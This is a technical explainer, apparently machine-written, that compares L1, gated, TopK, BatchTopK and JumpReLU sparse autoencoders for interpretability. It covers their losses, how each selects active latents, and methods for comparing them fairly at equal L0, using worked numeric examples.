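# Comparing L1, gated, TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders fairly

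## What are the four kinds of sparse autoencoder, and how does each decide which latents are active?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mostly on language models. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, with each concept getting its own direction and only a few concepts present at any moment. If that is right, searching for sparse sums should recover the directions. Learning such a list, or dictionary, from data is an older idea, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,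 2026) traces to research on sparse coding in the 1990s.

The four most common kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the literature are L1, gated, TopK and JumpReLU. They have the same decoder and nearly the same encoder, but differ in the rule that decides which latents are active and in their training loss. Papers usually rank them on a plot of reconstruction quality against sparsity, so those two quantities need defining first.

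### From an activation to its reconstruction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token. Call one such activation vector $x$, with $n$ entries. It may come from the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to) or from the output of a layer's attention or MLP block. The encoder of an SAE first computes a pre-activation for each of its $M$ hidden units:

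$$\pi(x) = W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}$$

Each pre-activation is the dot product of $x$ with that unit's encoder direction, plus a bias. An activation function $\sigma$ then turns the pre-activations into $f(x) = \sigma(\pi(x))$, a list of $M$ non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. These hidden units are the latents. The decoder adds up the directions of the active ones:

$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

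Here $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is the direction for latent $i$, and the columns together form the dictionary. The width, $M$, is normally many times $n$. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a model trained on the board game Othello, used 8,192 latents for vectors of 512 entries. Many implementations also subtract $b_{dec}$ from $x$ before encoding, which is equivalent to changing $b_{enc}$.

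### Sparsity, error and loss

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

Reconstruction error is the mean squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

A ratio of zero means the reconstruction is perfect, and a ratio of one means it is no better than ignoring the input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the paper on TopK SAEs, calls this ratio normalised MSE. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the paper on JumpReLU SAEs, calls it the fraction of variance unexplained.

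A small error can still do harm if it falls on directions that the model relies on. Researchers therefore splice $\hat{x}$ into the running model in place of $x$ and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. Write $CE(x)$ for the model's ordinary average prediction loss (cross-entropy), $CE(\hat{x})$ for its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $CE(0)$ for its loss with the activation set to zero. Then

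$$\text{delta loss} = CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)$$

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE(\hat{x}) - CE(x)}{CE(0) - CE(x)}$$

The formula for loss recovered is from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), which introduced gated SAEs. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses an equivalent formula, arranged differently.

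Delta loss and loss recovered can give very different impressions of the same SAE, as the gated paper's results for Gemma-7B show. The model's ordinary loss on the test text was 2.5426. In the residual stream at layer 13, an L1 SAE with an L0 of 14.3 raised the loss to 3.4423, a delta loss of 0.90. Zeroing the residual stream there raises the loss to 30.36, so this SAE recovered 96.8% of the loss. At the MLP output of the same layer, another L1 SAE, with an L0 of 80.8, raised the loss to 2.5556, a delta loss of 0.013, which is about seventy times smaller. But its loss recovered was much lower, at 71.3%, because zeroing the MLP output raises the loss only to 2.5878.

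Gao and colleagues object to the loss recovered metric because its baseline, zeroing the residual stream, is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet GPT-4 with that SAE spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The percentage can also pass 100. At one attention output in Gemma-7B, an L1 SAE with an L0 of 0.0, which is effectively a constant vector, scored 121%. Replacing that activation with its mean lowered the loss, which the gated paper attributes to a mismatch between the text used for the SAEs and Gemma's pretraining data. The two measures still rank SAEs at one site identically, because $CE(x)$ and $CE(0)$ are constants for a fixed model, site and test text. Averages of loss recovered across sites warrant more caution.

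### One SAE is a point, a sweep is a curve

For any given method and width, fewer active latents normally mean a worse reconstruction. Each trained SAE therefore gives one point on a plot of error against L0, and comparing two points at different L0 values seldom shows which method is better. In the Othello study, eight families of SAE trained at their own default settings had L0 values ranging from 32.5 to 1,808. An SAE with fifty times as many active latents should reconstruct better whatever its design.

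To compare types fairly, researchers can train many SAEs of each type at the same width with different sparsity settings, then plot each SAE's error against its L0. The lowest error at each L0 forms that type's frontier, and one type beats another over a range of L0 if its frontier is lower throughout that range. Karvonen and colleagues recommend sweeping L0 from 20 to 200 with directly comparable baselines, because scores on many evaluations change with sparsity and a single SAE can score well just because its L0 suits the evaluation.

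Some SAEs in a sweep train badly. Among the gated paper's L1 SAEs for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, one with an L0 of 25.2 recovered 90.7% of the loss, while a sparser one with an L0 of 21.3 recovered 95.7%. Dead latents, which almost never activate, explain part of the difference. Only 3% of the latents were alive in the worse SAE, compared with more than 99% in the better one, so the worse SAE's dictionary was effectively much smaller than its width suggests. The frontier excludes a failed run only if the sweep contains a successful run nearby, so its position depends on how well training went as well as on the activation rule.

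### L1: a ReLU and a price on activation

The L1 SAE, which papers also call the ReLU, standard, vanilla or baseline SAE, follows a recipe that Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2023. Its activation function is the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

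In an L1 autoencoder, a latent is active when its pre-activation is above zero. The first term of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The researcher wants to limit L0, the number of active latents, but as Barez and colleagues explain, L0's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The sum of activations is used instead because it has a useful gradient, but it penalizes strong activations more than weak ones, which biases the values of active latents downwards (an effect known as shrinkage).

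The penalty also needs a safeguard against rescaling. Halving a latent's encoder weights and bias halves its activation. If the length of its decoder direction is doubled at the same time, the product $f_i d_i$ stays the same, and so does the reconstruction. The latent is still active on the same tokens, so L0 doesn't change either, but the latent's share of the penalty halves. Training could repeat this step until the penalty was almost zero, with no gain in sparsity.

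There are two standard ways of closing the loophole. Bricken's team fixed every decoder column at length one, and Gao and colleagues do so by rescaling the columns after each training step. The other way, from a 2024 update by Anthropic researchers, builds the length into the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

Halving $f_i$ while doubling $\|d_i\|$ now leaves the penalty where it was, and the columns can have any length.

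A ReLU also has a limitation that is separate from the penalty. The point at which the pre-activation crosses zero determines whether the latent fires, and the strength of the activation is measured from that same point. The gated paper illustrates this with a toy example, offered as intuition and not tested empirically. In the example, a concept is present half the time. When it is absent, the projection of $x$ onto the latent's encoder direction is noise centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, caused by other concepts whose directions overlap. When it is present, the projection is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

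A ReLU with a cut-off of 0 gives the right magnitudes, but the latent fires on half of the tokens where the concept is absent. Raising the cut-off to 1 reduces that share to about 16%, but the ReLU then subtracts 1 from every projection above the cut-off, so a projection of 2 produces an output of 1. Doubling the output corrects that case but distorts others, turning 1.5 into 1 and 2.5 into 3. A function that returns zero below 1 and the unchanged projection above it keeps the lower rate of false activations without distorting the magnitudes. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs each obtain something like that function in a different way.

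### Gated: one path to detect, another to measure

The gated SAE, from Google DeepMind in April 2024, divides the encoder's two jobs between two paths. A gate determines which latents are active, and a magnitude path determines how strongly:

$$\pi_{gate}(x) = W_{gate}\,x + b_{gate}, \qquad \pi_{mag}(x) = W_{mag}\,x + b_{mag}$$

$$f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi_{gate}(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(\pi_{mag}(x))$$

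The step function $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is one if the condition holds and zero otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Two complete encoders would raise the parameter count by half, so the design ties their weights. Each latent's magnitude weights are its gate weights times a positive scale $e^{r}$, with $r$ learned, and the two biases stay separate. This adds only $2M$ parameters to an L1 SAE. In ablations on a one-layer model, untied encoders did slightly worse than tied ones.

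Training is harder than the architecture suggests. The natural move is to put the sparsity penalty on the gate's output, but a step function is flat on both sides of its jump and passes back no gradient. The loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues settled on in the gated paper has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}(f(x))\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_{gate,i}(x)) \;+\; \|x-\hat{x}_{frozen}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}(x)))\|^2$$

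The first term is the ordinary reconstruction loss on the SAE's actual output. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive part of the gate's pre-activations, which has a useful gradient, unlike the gate's step function. With only these two terms, the penalty would keep lowering the gate's bias, because the reconstruction loss can't send a gradient through the step to counter it. The third term therefore penalizes poor reconstruction from the gate's positive pre-activations themselves, which raises the loss when a gate stays closed but its latent is needed.

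The third term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradients do not change the decoder. This term rebuilds $x$ from numbers the penalty has biased downwards. If it could also train the decoder, the dictionary would adjust to those biased numbers, which the design is meant to avoid. Unfreezing the decoder reduced performance in the same one-layer model. Freezing may matter less than that ablation suggests, because in the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with an unfrozen decoder and the penalty that includes decoder norms, and reached a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. Because the decoder runs twice, a gated training step takes up to 50% more compute than an L1 step at the same width. The third term is not used after training.

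With tied weights, the two paths collapse into one. Consider a single latent with gate weights $w_{gate}$, magnitude weights $w_{mag} = \rho\,w_{gate}$ and $\rho = e^{r} > 0$. The gate is open when

$$w_{gate}\cdot x + b_{gate} > 0$$

Multiplying by $\rho$ does not change the direction of the inequality, so the condition is the same as $w_{mag}\cdot x + \rho\,b_{gate} > 0$. Let $z = w_{mag}\cdot x + b_{mag}$ be the magnitude path's pre-activation. Adding $b_{mag}$ to both sides and rearranging gives

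$$z > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{mag} - \rho\,b_{gate}$$

The latent therefore outputs $z$ when $z$ exceeds $\theta$ and zero otherwise, which is the JumpReLU function. (If $\theta$ is negative, the ReLU in the magnitude path makes the latent behave as a plain ReLU.) The toy case needs a latent of this kind with $\rho = 1$, $b_{mag} = 0$ and $b_{gate} = -1$, which give a threshold of 1.

A tied gated SAE and a JumpReLU SAE of the same width can compute the same encoder functions. If a paper finds a gap between their frontiers, it must come from the losses or something else in training, not from the encoder's form.

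### TopK: a fixed number of winners

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, reviving a 2013 design by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey, dropped the penalty and wrote the sparsity into the activation function:

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}(W_{enc}\,x), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Whether a latent is active thus depends on the other latents' pre-activations as well as its own, so the same value can be kept on one token and zeroed on another. TopK can be seen as a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly $k$ latents are active. Strictly, $k$ is a maximum because the OpenAI code also applies a ReLU, but the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive at reasonable values of $k$.

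The loss doesn't penalize the magnitude of active latents, so it doesn't push them to shrink. It also can't be lowered by lengthening the decoder columns, so fixing their length is optional. Gao's team still fixed it because doing so slightly reduced the error.

The weak spot is dead latents. A latent outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction and so receives no gradient, and one that falls out of contention on every token has no way back. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in the OpenAI experiments. One countermeasure is to start each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. The other is an auxiliary loss, AuxK. Training flags a latent as dead if it has not been active for some 10 million tokens. It then takes the error left by the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and lets the 512 dead latents with the largest pre-activations try to rebuild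 it as $\hat{e}$. The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|^2$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. Dead latents thereby get a gradient towards whatever the living ones are missing, at a cost of about 10% more compute. In the 16-million-latent SAE only 7% of latents were dead at the end. A TopK SAE "trained on reconstruction error alone" is therefore, in practice, an SAE trained with an extra loss and a particular initialisation.

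Forcing every token to use the same number of latents is probably wasteful, as Gao's team acknowledged. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $B \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens. Tokens still average $k$ active latents, but in one of the paper's SAEs the number for individual tokens ranged from one to more than 80.

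### JumpReLU: a learned threshold for every latent

The JumpReLU SAE, which the DeepMind group published in July 2024, gives latent $i$ its own positive threshold $\theta_i$ and learns it directly:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Its loss charges for the number of active latents, with no L1 stand-in:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0 = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i H(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i)$$

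$H$ is again the step function, which is one above zero and zero below. The penalty is the same for strong and weak activations, so it doesn't push magnitudes down.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot train $\theta_i$ because the loss on a batch of tokens is a step function of $\theta_i$, with zero slope everywhere except at the jumps. If the threshold rises slightly and no pre-activation lies between the old and new thresholds, the same latents stay active with the same values, so neither term of the loss changes. If a pre-activation does lie there, the loss jumps.

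Averaged over all possible tokens, the staircase smooths out into a slope. Pre-activations spread continuously over a range, with some density $p_i(\theta_i)$ at the threshold, so raising the threshold slightly always switches off a small share of activations. Each loss of an active latent saves $\lambda$ and makes the reconstruction worse by some amount. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the slope exactly:

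$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \big(\mathbb{E}[\,I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\,] - \lambda\big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

$I_i$ is the amount by which a borderline activation of latent $i$ reduces the reconstruction loss. If borderline activations reduce it by more than $\lambda$ on average, the slope is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold, letting more of them through. If they reduce it by less, the threshold rises. The threshold settles where the average reduction equals $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ sets how much squared error a borderline activation must remove, on average, to justify one more active latent.

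What remains is to estimate that slope from a finite batch, in which practically no pre-activation equals $\theta_i$ exactly. The estimate uses the near misses. Choose a window of width $\varepsilon$, the bandwidth, centred on the threshold, and average over the $N$ tokens of the batch:

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

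In the simplest version, $K$ is one inside the window and zero outside. For example, with a threshold of 0.010 and a bandwidth of 0.001, only pre-activations between 0.0095 and 0.0105 influence the threshold. A latent that fires at 0.03 on some token is active, but that activation is too far above the threshold to influence it.

In code, this takes the form of a straight-through estimator: the forward pass runs the true discontinuous function, and the backward pass substitutes an invented derivative for the one that is zero or undefined. The substitutes here are

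$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) \to -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}H(z-\theta) \to -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The chain rule gives the loss gradient for one token as $-I_i/\theta_i$ times the JumpReLU derivative plus $\lambda$ times the step derivative. With the substitute derivatives inserted, $\theta_i$ cancels, leaving $(I_i - \lambda)K/\varepsilon$, the term averaged in the batch estimate. The method therefore estimates the true gradient of the expected loss, whereas straight-through estimators are often justified by little more than the observation that they work.

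The gradient is an estimate, and its accuracy depends on the bandwidth. A narrow window includes few tokens, which makes the gradients noisy, while a wide one includes activations that aren't close to the threshold, which biases them. The DeepMind team used 0.001 for activations scaled to a mean squared norm of one, and found that this value transferred well between models and layers. The shape of the kernel $K$ made little difference.

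In a JumpReLU SAE, the L0 penalty sends a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights learn from reconstruction error alone, as they do in a TopK SAE.

### The control knobs

TopK and BatchTopK take the desired number of active latents as an input. With the other types, the researcher only learns L0 after training, and $\lambda$ predicts it poorly. On the layer 20 residual stream of Gemma-7B, the gated paper's runs with $\lambda = 0.0001$ ended at an L0 of 13.8 for an L1 SAE and 212.1 for a gated one. The two losses penalise different quantities, and the team also scaled the reconstruction term differently in the two sets of runs. The same $\lambda$ may also not give the same L0 on different models. To bring JumpReLU SAEs to an L0 of about 16, Bussmann and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.004 for GPT-2 Small and 0.02 for Gemma 2 2B.

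They count the need for such searches as a major drawback of JumpReLU. That is fair to the loss as first stated, but the JumpReLU paper itself contains a way round it, which replaces the penalty with

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L_0^{target}} - 1\right)^2$$

On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, SAEs trained with this version finished close to their target L0 and showed a similar relationship between fidelity and sparsity.

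| Type | A latent is active when | Control for sparsity | Can L0 be set in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | its pre-activation is above zero | coefficient $\lambda$ on the sum of activations | No |
| Gated | its gate pre-activation is above zero | coefficient $\lambda$ on the sum of positive gate pre-activations | No |
| TopK | its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest on the token | $k$ | Yes, for every token |
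| BatchTopK | its activation is among the $B \times k$ largest in a batch of $B$ tokens | $k$ | Yes, as an average over the training batch |
| JumpReLU | its pre-activation exceeds its own learned threshold | coefficient $\lambda$ on the number of active latents | Not with the basic loss; approximately with the target-L0 loss |

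## How can autoencoders with different sparsity controls be compared at the same L0?

Only TopK and BatchTopK SAEs take L0 as a setting, so comparing them with the other types requires another way to match L0 across all of them.

*From States to Dynamics* tried to detect illegal Othello moves from how much a model's activations changed from one move to the next, measured in the latents of eight SAE families: L1, gated, TopK, BatchTopK and four less common ones. L0 varied fiftyfold across the SAEs at their default settings, so there was no way to tell whether a difference in detection came from the architecture or the sparsity.

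To compare the families at about the same L0, the study first picked from a large grid of trained SAEs the configuration in each family with the best average across four quality metrics. The L0 values of these eight configurations averaged 219.16, which became the shared target. The study then chose the SAE in each family whose L0 was closest to the target on a log scale, regardless of its quality score.

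This takes little compute if the grid already exists, but the match is loose. The chosen SAEs ranged in L0 from 183.79 to 260.13, so the densest had 1.42 times as many active latents as the sparsest. The target also depends on which families are included, and one of them could not exceed an L0 of about 183 at any setting. The result applies only near the chosen L0. The gated SAE detected illegal moves best, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would still lead at an L0 of 50. It also doesn't show how much the remaining factor of 1.42 matters, because that depends on how steeply quality changes with L0, which can't be measured from one SAE per family.

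### Sweeping and comparing curves

Training each type of SAE at several sparsity settings shows how its loss changes with L0. For the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, varying $\lambda$ for JumpReLU and gated SAEs and $k$ for TopK. They then plotted delta loss against L0 and compared the curves. Individual SAEs don't need matching L0 values, as long as the curves cover the same range.

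This method requires many training runs. The paper's automated interpretability test covered three SAE types at nine sites in the model, with five or six sparsity levels each. This required 154 SAEs, each trained on 8 billion tokens. Adding a second width would have doubled the number of SAEs.

Sweeps can also fail to cover the relevant range of L0. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 for every combination of layer, width and SAE type, but they acknowledge that SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty may miss these targets. Each target is double the last, which spaces the targets evenly on a log axis.

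*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new activation function and tests it against SAEBench's released SAEs. One of its tables shows how far the released SAEs miss their L0 targets. For Pythia-160m, a small open language model, the L1 SAEs in the group near an L0 of 40 have L0 values of 44, 55 and 59 at widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536. The JumpReLU SAEs in the same group are closer, at 38, 38 and 36. The group near 20 contains no L1 SAEs. One of the L1 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B has an L0 of 1,272, about twice the highest target.

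Missing a target L0 matters little in a plot of curves, where each SAE sits at its true L0. It matters when someone compares SAEs across a row labelled "L0 of 40" as if the label were exact, or averages scores over a band of L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues average scores over L0 values from 40 to 200 in one figure to show how each type changes with width, but they warn against using it to compare types, because each type's SAEs are spread differently within the band.

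### Interpolating between swept points

Comparing SAEs at one exact L0 sometimes requires interpolation. Gao and colleagues wanted to show how error falls with width at an L0 of 128. Their TopK SAEs could have exactly that L0, but the other types could not, so they interpolated linearly between each type's neighbouring points, with error and L0 both on log scales, to estimate the error at 128.

For two points $(L_1, E_1)$ and $(L_2, E_2)$ on the same curve, the interpolated error at an L0 of $L$ is

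$$E(L) = E_1\left(\frac{L}{L_1}\right)^{s}, \qquad s = \frac{\log(E_2/E_1)}{\log(L_2/L_1)}$$

The slope $s$ is negative and converts a mismatch in L0 into a difference in error. If $s$ is −0.3, an SAE with 10% more active latents should have about 3% less error for that reason alone.

Yin and colleagues tabulate SAEBench figures, some of which make a good test. The SAEs have 4,096 latents and read the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160m. Error is given as mean squared error per token, multiplied by 100.

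| Type | Target L0 | Actual L0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 20 | 3.11 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 19 | 3.34 |
| TopK | 40 | 40 | 2.50 |
| JumpReLU | 40 | 38 | 2.62 |
| L1 | 40 | 44 | 3.68 |

At the target of 40, TopK appears to beat JumpReLU by 0.12. But the TopK SAE had two more latents to work with. The slope between the two TopK points is

$$s = \frac{\log(2.50/3.11)}{\log(40/20)} \approx -0.315$$

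and the TopK error at an L0 of 38 is therefore about

$$2.50 \times \left(\frac{38}{40}\right)^{-0.315} \approx 2.54$$

The gap at equal L0 is about 0.08. A mismatch of two latents produced a third of the apparent advantage.

Even that figure depends on the shape of the curve between the points. A straight line on ordinary axes would put TopK at 2.56 and attribute half of the gap to the mismatch. Log axes usually suit these curves better, but this curve bends on log axes too. Its slope is −0.315 between L0 values of 20 and 40, and −0.47 between 40 and 160, where the error is 1.30. If the curve steepens smoothly, it lies slightly above the straight log-axis segment from 20 to 40, and the true value at 38 is between 2.54 and 2.56.

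The bend matters more at higher L0. The JumpReLU SAE with a target L0 of 160 ended at 155, with an error of 1.34 against TopK's 1.30 at 160. Between 160 and 640, the TopK error falls from 1.30 to 0.15, a slope of −1.56. Pythia's residual stream has only 768 entries, and Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the size of the vector. The local slope at 160 could be anywhere between −0.47 and −1.56, which puts TopK's error at 155 between 1.32 and 1.37. JumpReLU's 1.34 falls inside that range, so we can't tell from these points alone which type has the lower error. The runs with targets of 80 and 320 narrow the range, and closer spacing would narrow it further.

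JumpReLU has points on both sides of an L0 of 20, at 19 and 38, so interpolating between them is safer than extending the TopK curve below its sparsest SAE. JumpReLU's interpolated error at 20 is 3.28, which shrinks its gap with TopK from 0.23 to 0.17.

Noise in the two endpoints also affects the result. The table has only one SAE per type at each sparsity level, so it can't show how much the 2.62 would change with another random seed. The remaining gap of 0.08 may be real, but these numbers alone don't establish that.

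### Putting the target into the loss

A researcher can instead train each SAE to arrive at the right L0. The target-L0 loss that Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed for JumpReLU SAEs does this with a penalty of $\lambda(n/T - 1)^2$, where $n$ is the number of latents active on a token and $T$ is the target. The ordinary L0 penalty charges the same $\lambda$ for every active latent, but here the charge for one more latent depends on the count. It is approximately

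$$\frac{2\lambda}{T}\left(\frac{n}{T} - 1\right)$$

This is positive above the target, zero at the target and negative below it. At the target, an extra latent still reduces reconstruction error, so training should settle slightly above it, where the marginal penalty equals that benefit. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the overshoot. The DeepMind team used $\lambda = 1$ on its scaled activations.

The formula has a side effect if applied to each token separately, as written. Averaged over tokens, the penalty splits into two parts:

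$$\lambda\left(\frac{\bar{n}}{T} - 1\right)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{\text{Var}(n)}{T^2}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the mean count. The second part penalises variation between tokens. Suppose the target is 40, half the tokens use 80 latents and the other half use none. The mean is exactly on target, yet every token pays the full $\lambda$. This pushes a JumpReLU SAE towards the uniform counts of TopK and takes away some of the freedom that its thresholds allow. Yin and colleagues take the average over tokens before squaring, which removes the second part. Two papers could both report "a target-L0 loss" and mean different constraints.

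Their paper also shows how matching L0 can go wrong when the count of active latents is approximate. They fine-tune an existing SAE, the teacher, at the teacher's L0, using an activation function that is a ratio of two polynomials whose learned coefficients are shared by all latents. This function has no threshold parameter, so they use a smooth approximation to the number of active latents. For SAEs that started from JumpReLU or TopK teachers, the approximation gave 190 to 209 when the true L0 was 160, and early training made the SAEs too sparse. Counting in a different way fixed this, but in one run with the new count, almost every latent became active on strongly negative inputs while the approximate count stayed at the target. They added another penalty to prevent this. A JumpReLU SAE is less prone to such errors because its forward pass counts active latents exactly and only the gradient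 is approximate.

Even with these fixes, the final L0 was close to the target but not exact. Yin and colleagues therefore measured L0 after training and, if it was more than 1% off, rescaled the target and trained again, up to three times. On one consumer GPU, this lengthened an upgrade from a few minutes to as much as an hour and a half. For a large SAE trained from scratch on billions of tokens, three extra runs would be a lot of compute for a 1% correction, and interpolation would take less.

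### Adjusting the coefficient during training

The target-L0 loss replaces the sparsity penalty, so it can't be used to test an L1 SAE with its usual loss. A controller can instead keep the penalty and adjust its coefficient during training to reach the target L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use one for the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial activations whose true directions are known.

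The controller multiplies $\lambda$ by a number $m$, which it updates after every batch. It first computes a smoothed L0, $\bar{\ell}$, by taking 99% of the previous value and 1% of the new batch's L0. With $\ell^*$ as the target, the size of the update is

$$\Delta = 0.0003 \times g \times \tanh\left(10\,\frac{|\bar{\ell} - \ell^*|}{\ell^*}\right)$$

and $m$ becomes $m(1+\Delta)$ if L0 is too high or $m(1-\Delta)$ if it is too low. The tanh caps the update at 0.03% per batch, however far off the SAE is. If the target is 25 and L0 is stuck at 30, $m$ doubles in about 2,400 batches. A full run has about 195,000.

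L0 responds to a change in the coefficient with a delay, so a controller that kept changing the coefficient at the full rate until L0 reached the target would overshoot. To prevent this, the factor $g$ drops from 1 to 0.01 when L0 is already moving towards the target, which makes the updates a hundred times smaller.

One run per SAE is then enough, with no search for $\lambda$ first. But the researcher has to choose the smoothing factors, the step size, the strength of the brake and the limits on $m$, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set to 0.01 and 100. If the target L0 can't be reached within those limits, $m$ stops at one of them and the SAE misses the target. One family in the Othello study could not exceed an L0 of about 183, so no controller could make it reach a higher target.

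The training schedule can also favour one type of SAE over another. The controller starts immediately for JumpReLU SAEs, but for L1 SAEs it waits until the penalty reaches full strength, a third of the way through training. The learning rate falls to zero over the last third, so an L1 SAE has only the middle third to reach the target L0 at the full learning rate. If its L0 is still drifting after that, its weights have less chance to adapt to the final coefficient than those of a TopK SAE, which uses the same $k$ from the first batch. Plotting L0 over training would show whether it was still drifting.

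### Stating the size of a gap

Once the curves are comparable, we can measure the gap between them vertically, as the difference in error at equal L0, or horizontally, as the difference in L0 at equal error. In the Pythia example, TopK has about 3% less error than JumpReLU at an L0 of 38. The interpolated TopK curve reaches JumpReLU's error of 2.62 at an L0 of about 34.5, which is 9% fewer active latents.

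The 3% gap in error at the same L0 and the gap of a little over 9% in L0 at the same error describe the same pair of curves. Dividing the first by the slope, 0.315, gives the second. Where a curve is shallow, a small gap in error corresponds to a large gap in L0, so reporting only one lets a paper show whichever gap looks better. Yin and colleagues report both, and note that one of their SAEs matches its L1 teacher's error with about half as many active latents.

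Percentage reductions in error can also mislead. At a width of 4,096, Yin and colleagues' method lowers the TopK error from 3.11 to 3.09 at an L0 of 20, and from 0.15 to 0.13 at an L0 of 640. The absolute gain is 0.02 both times, but the relative gain rises from 0.6% to 13.3% because, as they point out, the denser SAE had so little error left. A reader who saw only the percentages might think the method works far better on dense SAEs.

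A fitted curve uses every point in a sweep and is less sensitive to one bad run than a line between two neighbours. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted error as a function of both width $M$ and $k$:

$$E(M,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_M \log M + \gamma \log k \log M} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

The first term gives a straight line on log axes whose slope depends on width. The second is an error floor that remains at any width but falls as $k$ rises. With the fitted constants, 10% more active latents would lower the error of an SAE with 131,072 latents and a $k$ of 32 by about 1.5%. The Pythia curve between 20 and 40 active latents gives a reduction of about 3% for the same change, so a correction for mismatched L0 has to be estimated for the model and width under study.

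A fit can mislead if its assumed formula is wrong. This formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the size of the activation vector, and it would miss behaviour like the steep drop in the Pythia curve between 160 and 640. A formula that suits TopK may also suit L1 badly, and part of the measured gap between them would then be fitting error. Plotting the raw points with the fitted lines lets readers check the fit.

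Two SAEs can be compared without a fit or interpolation when one has both lower error and lower L0. In the table, the TopK SAE has an error of 3.11 with 20 active latents, while the L1 SAE has an error of 3.68 with 44, so correcting for L0 could not reverse their order.

A single figure for the gap between two types is misleading when their curves cross. If one type leads below an L0 of 60 and the other leads above it, the average difference depends mostly on how many points the researcher trained on each side. In SAEBench, the types separate clearly below an L0 of 100 and most of them converge between 100 and 500, so an average over the whole sweep would understate the differences at low L0 even without a crossing. Giving the gap at several L0 values and the range over which each type leads is more informative. Repeated runs are useful near the crossing, because a small change in either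 curve can move the crossing a long way.

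## How much of the L1 autoencoder's deficit is shrinkage?

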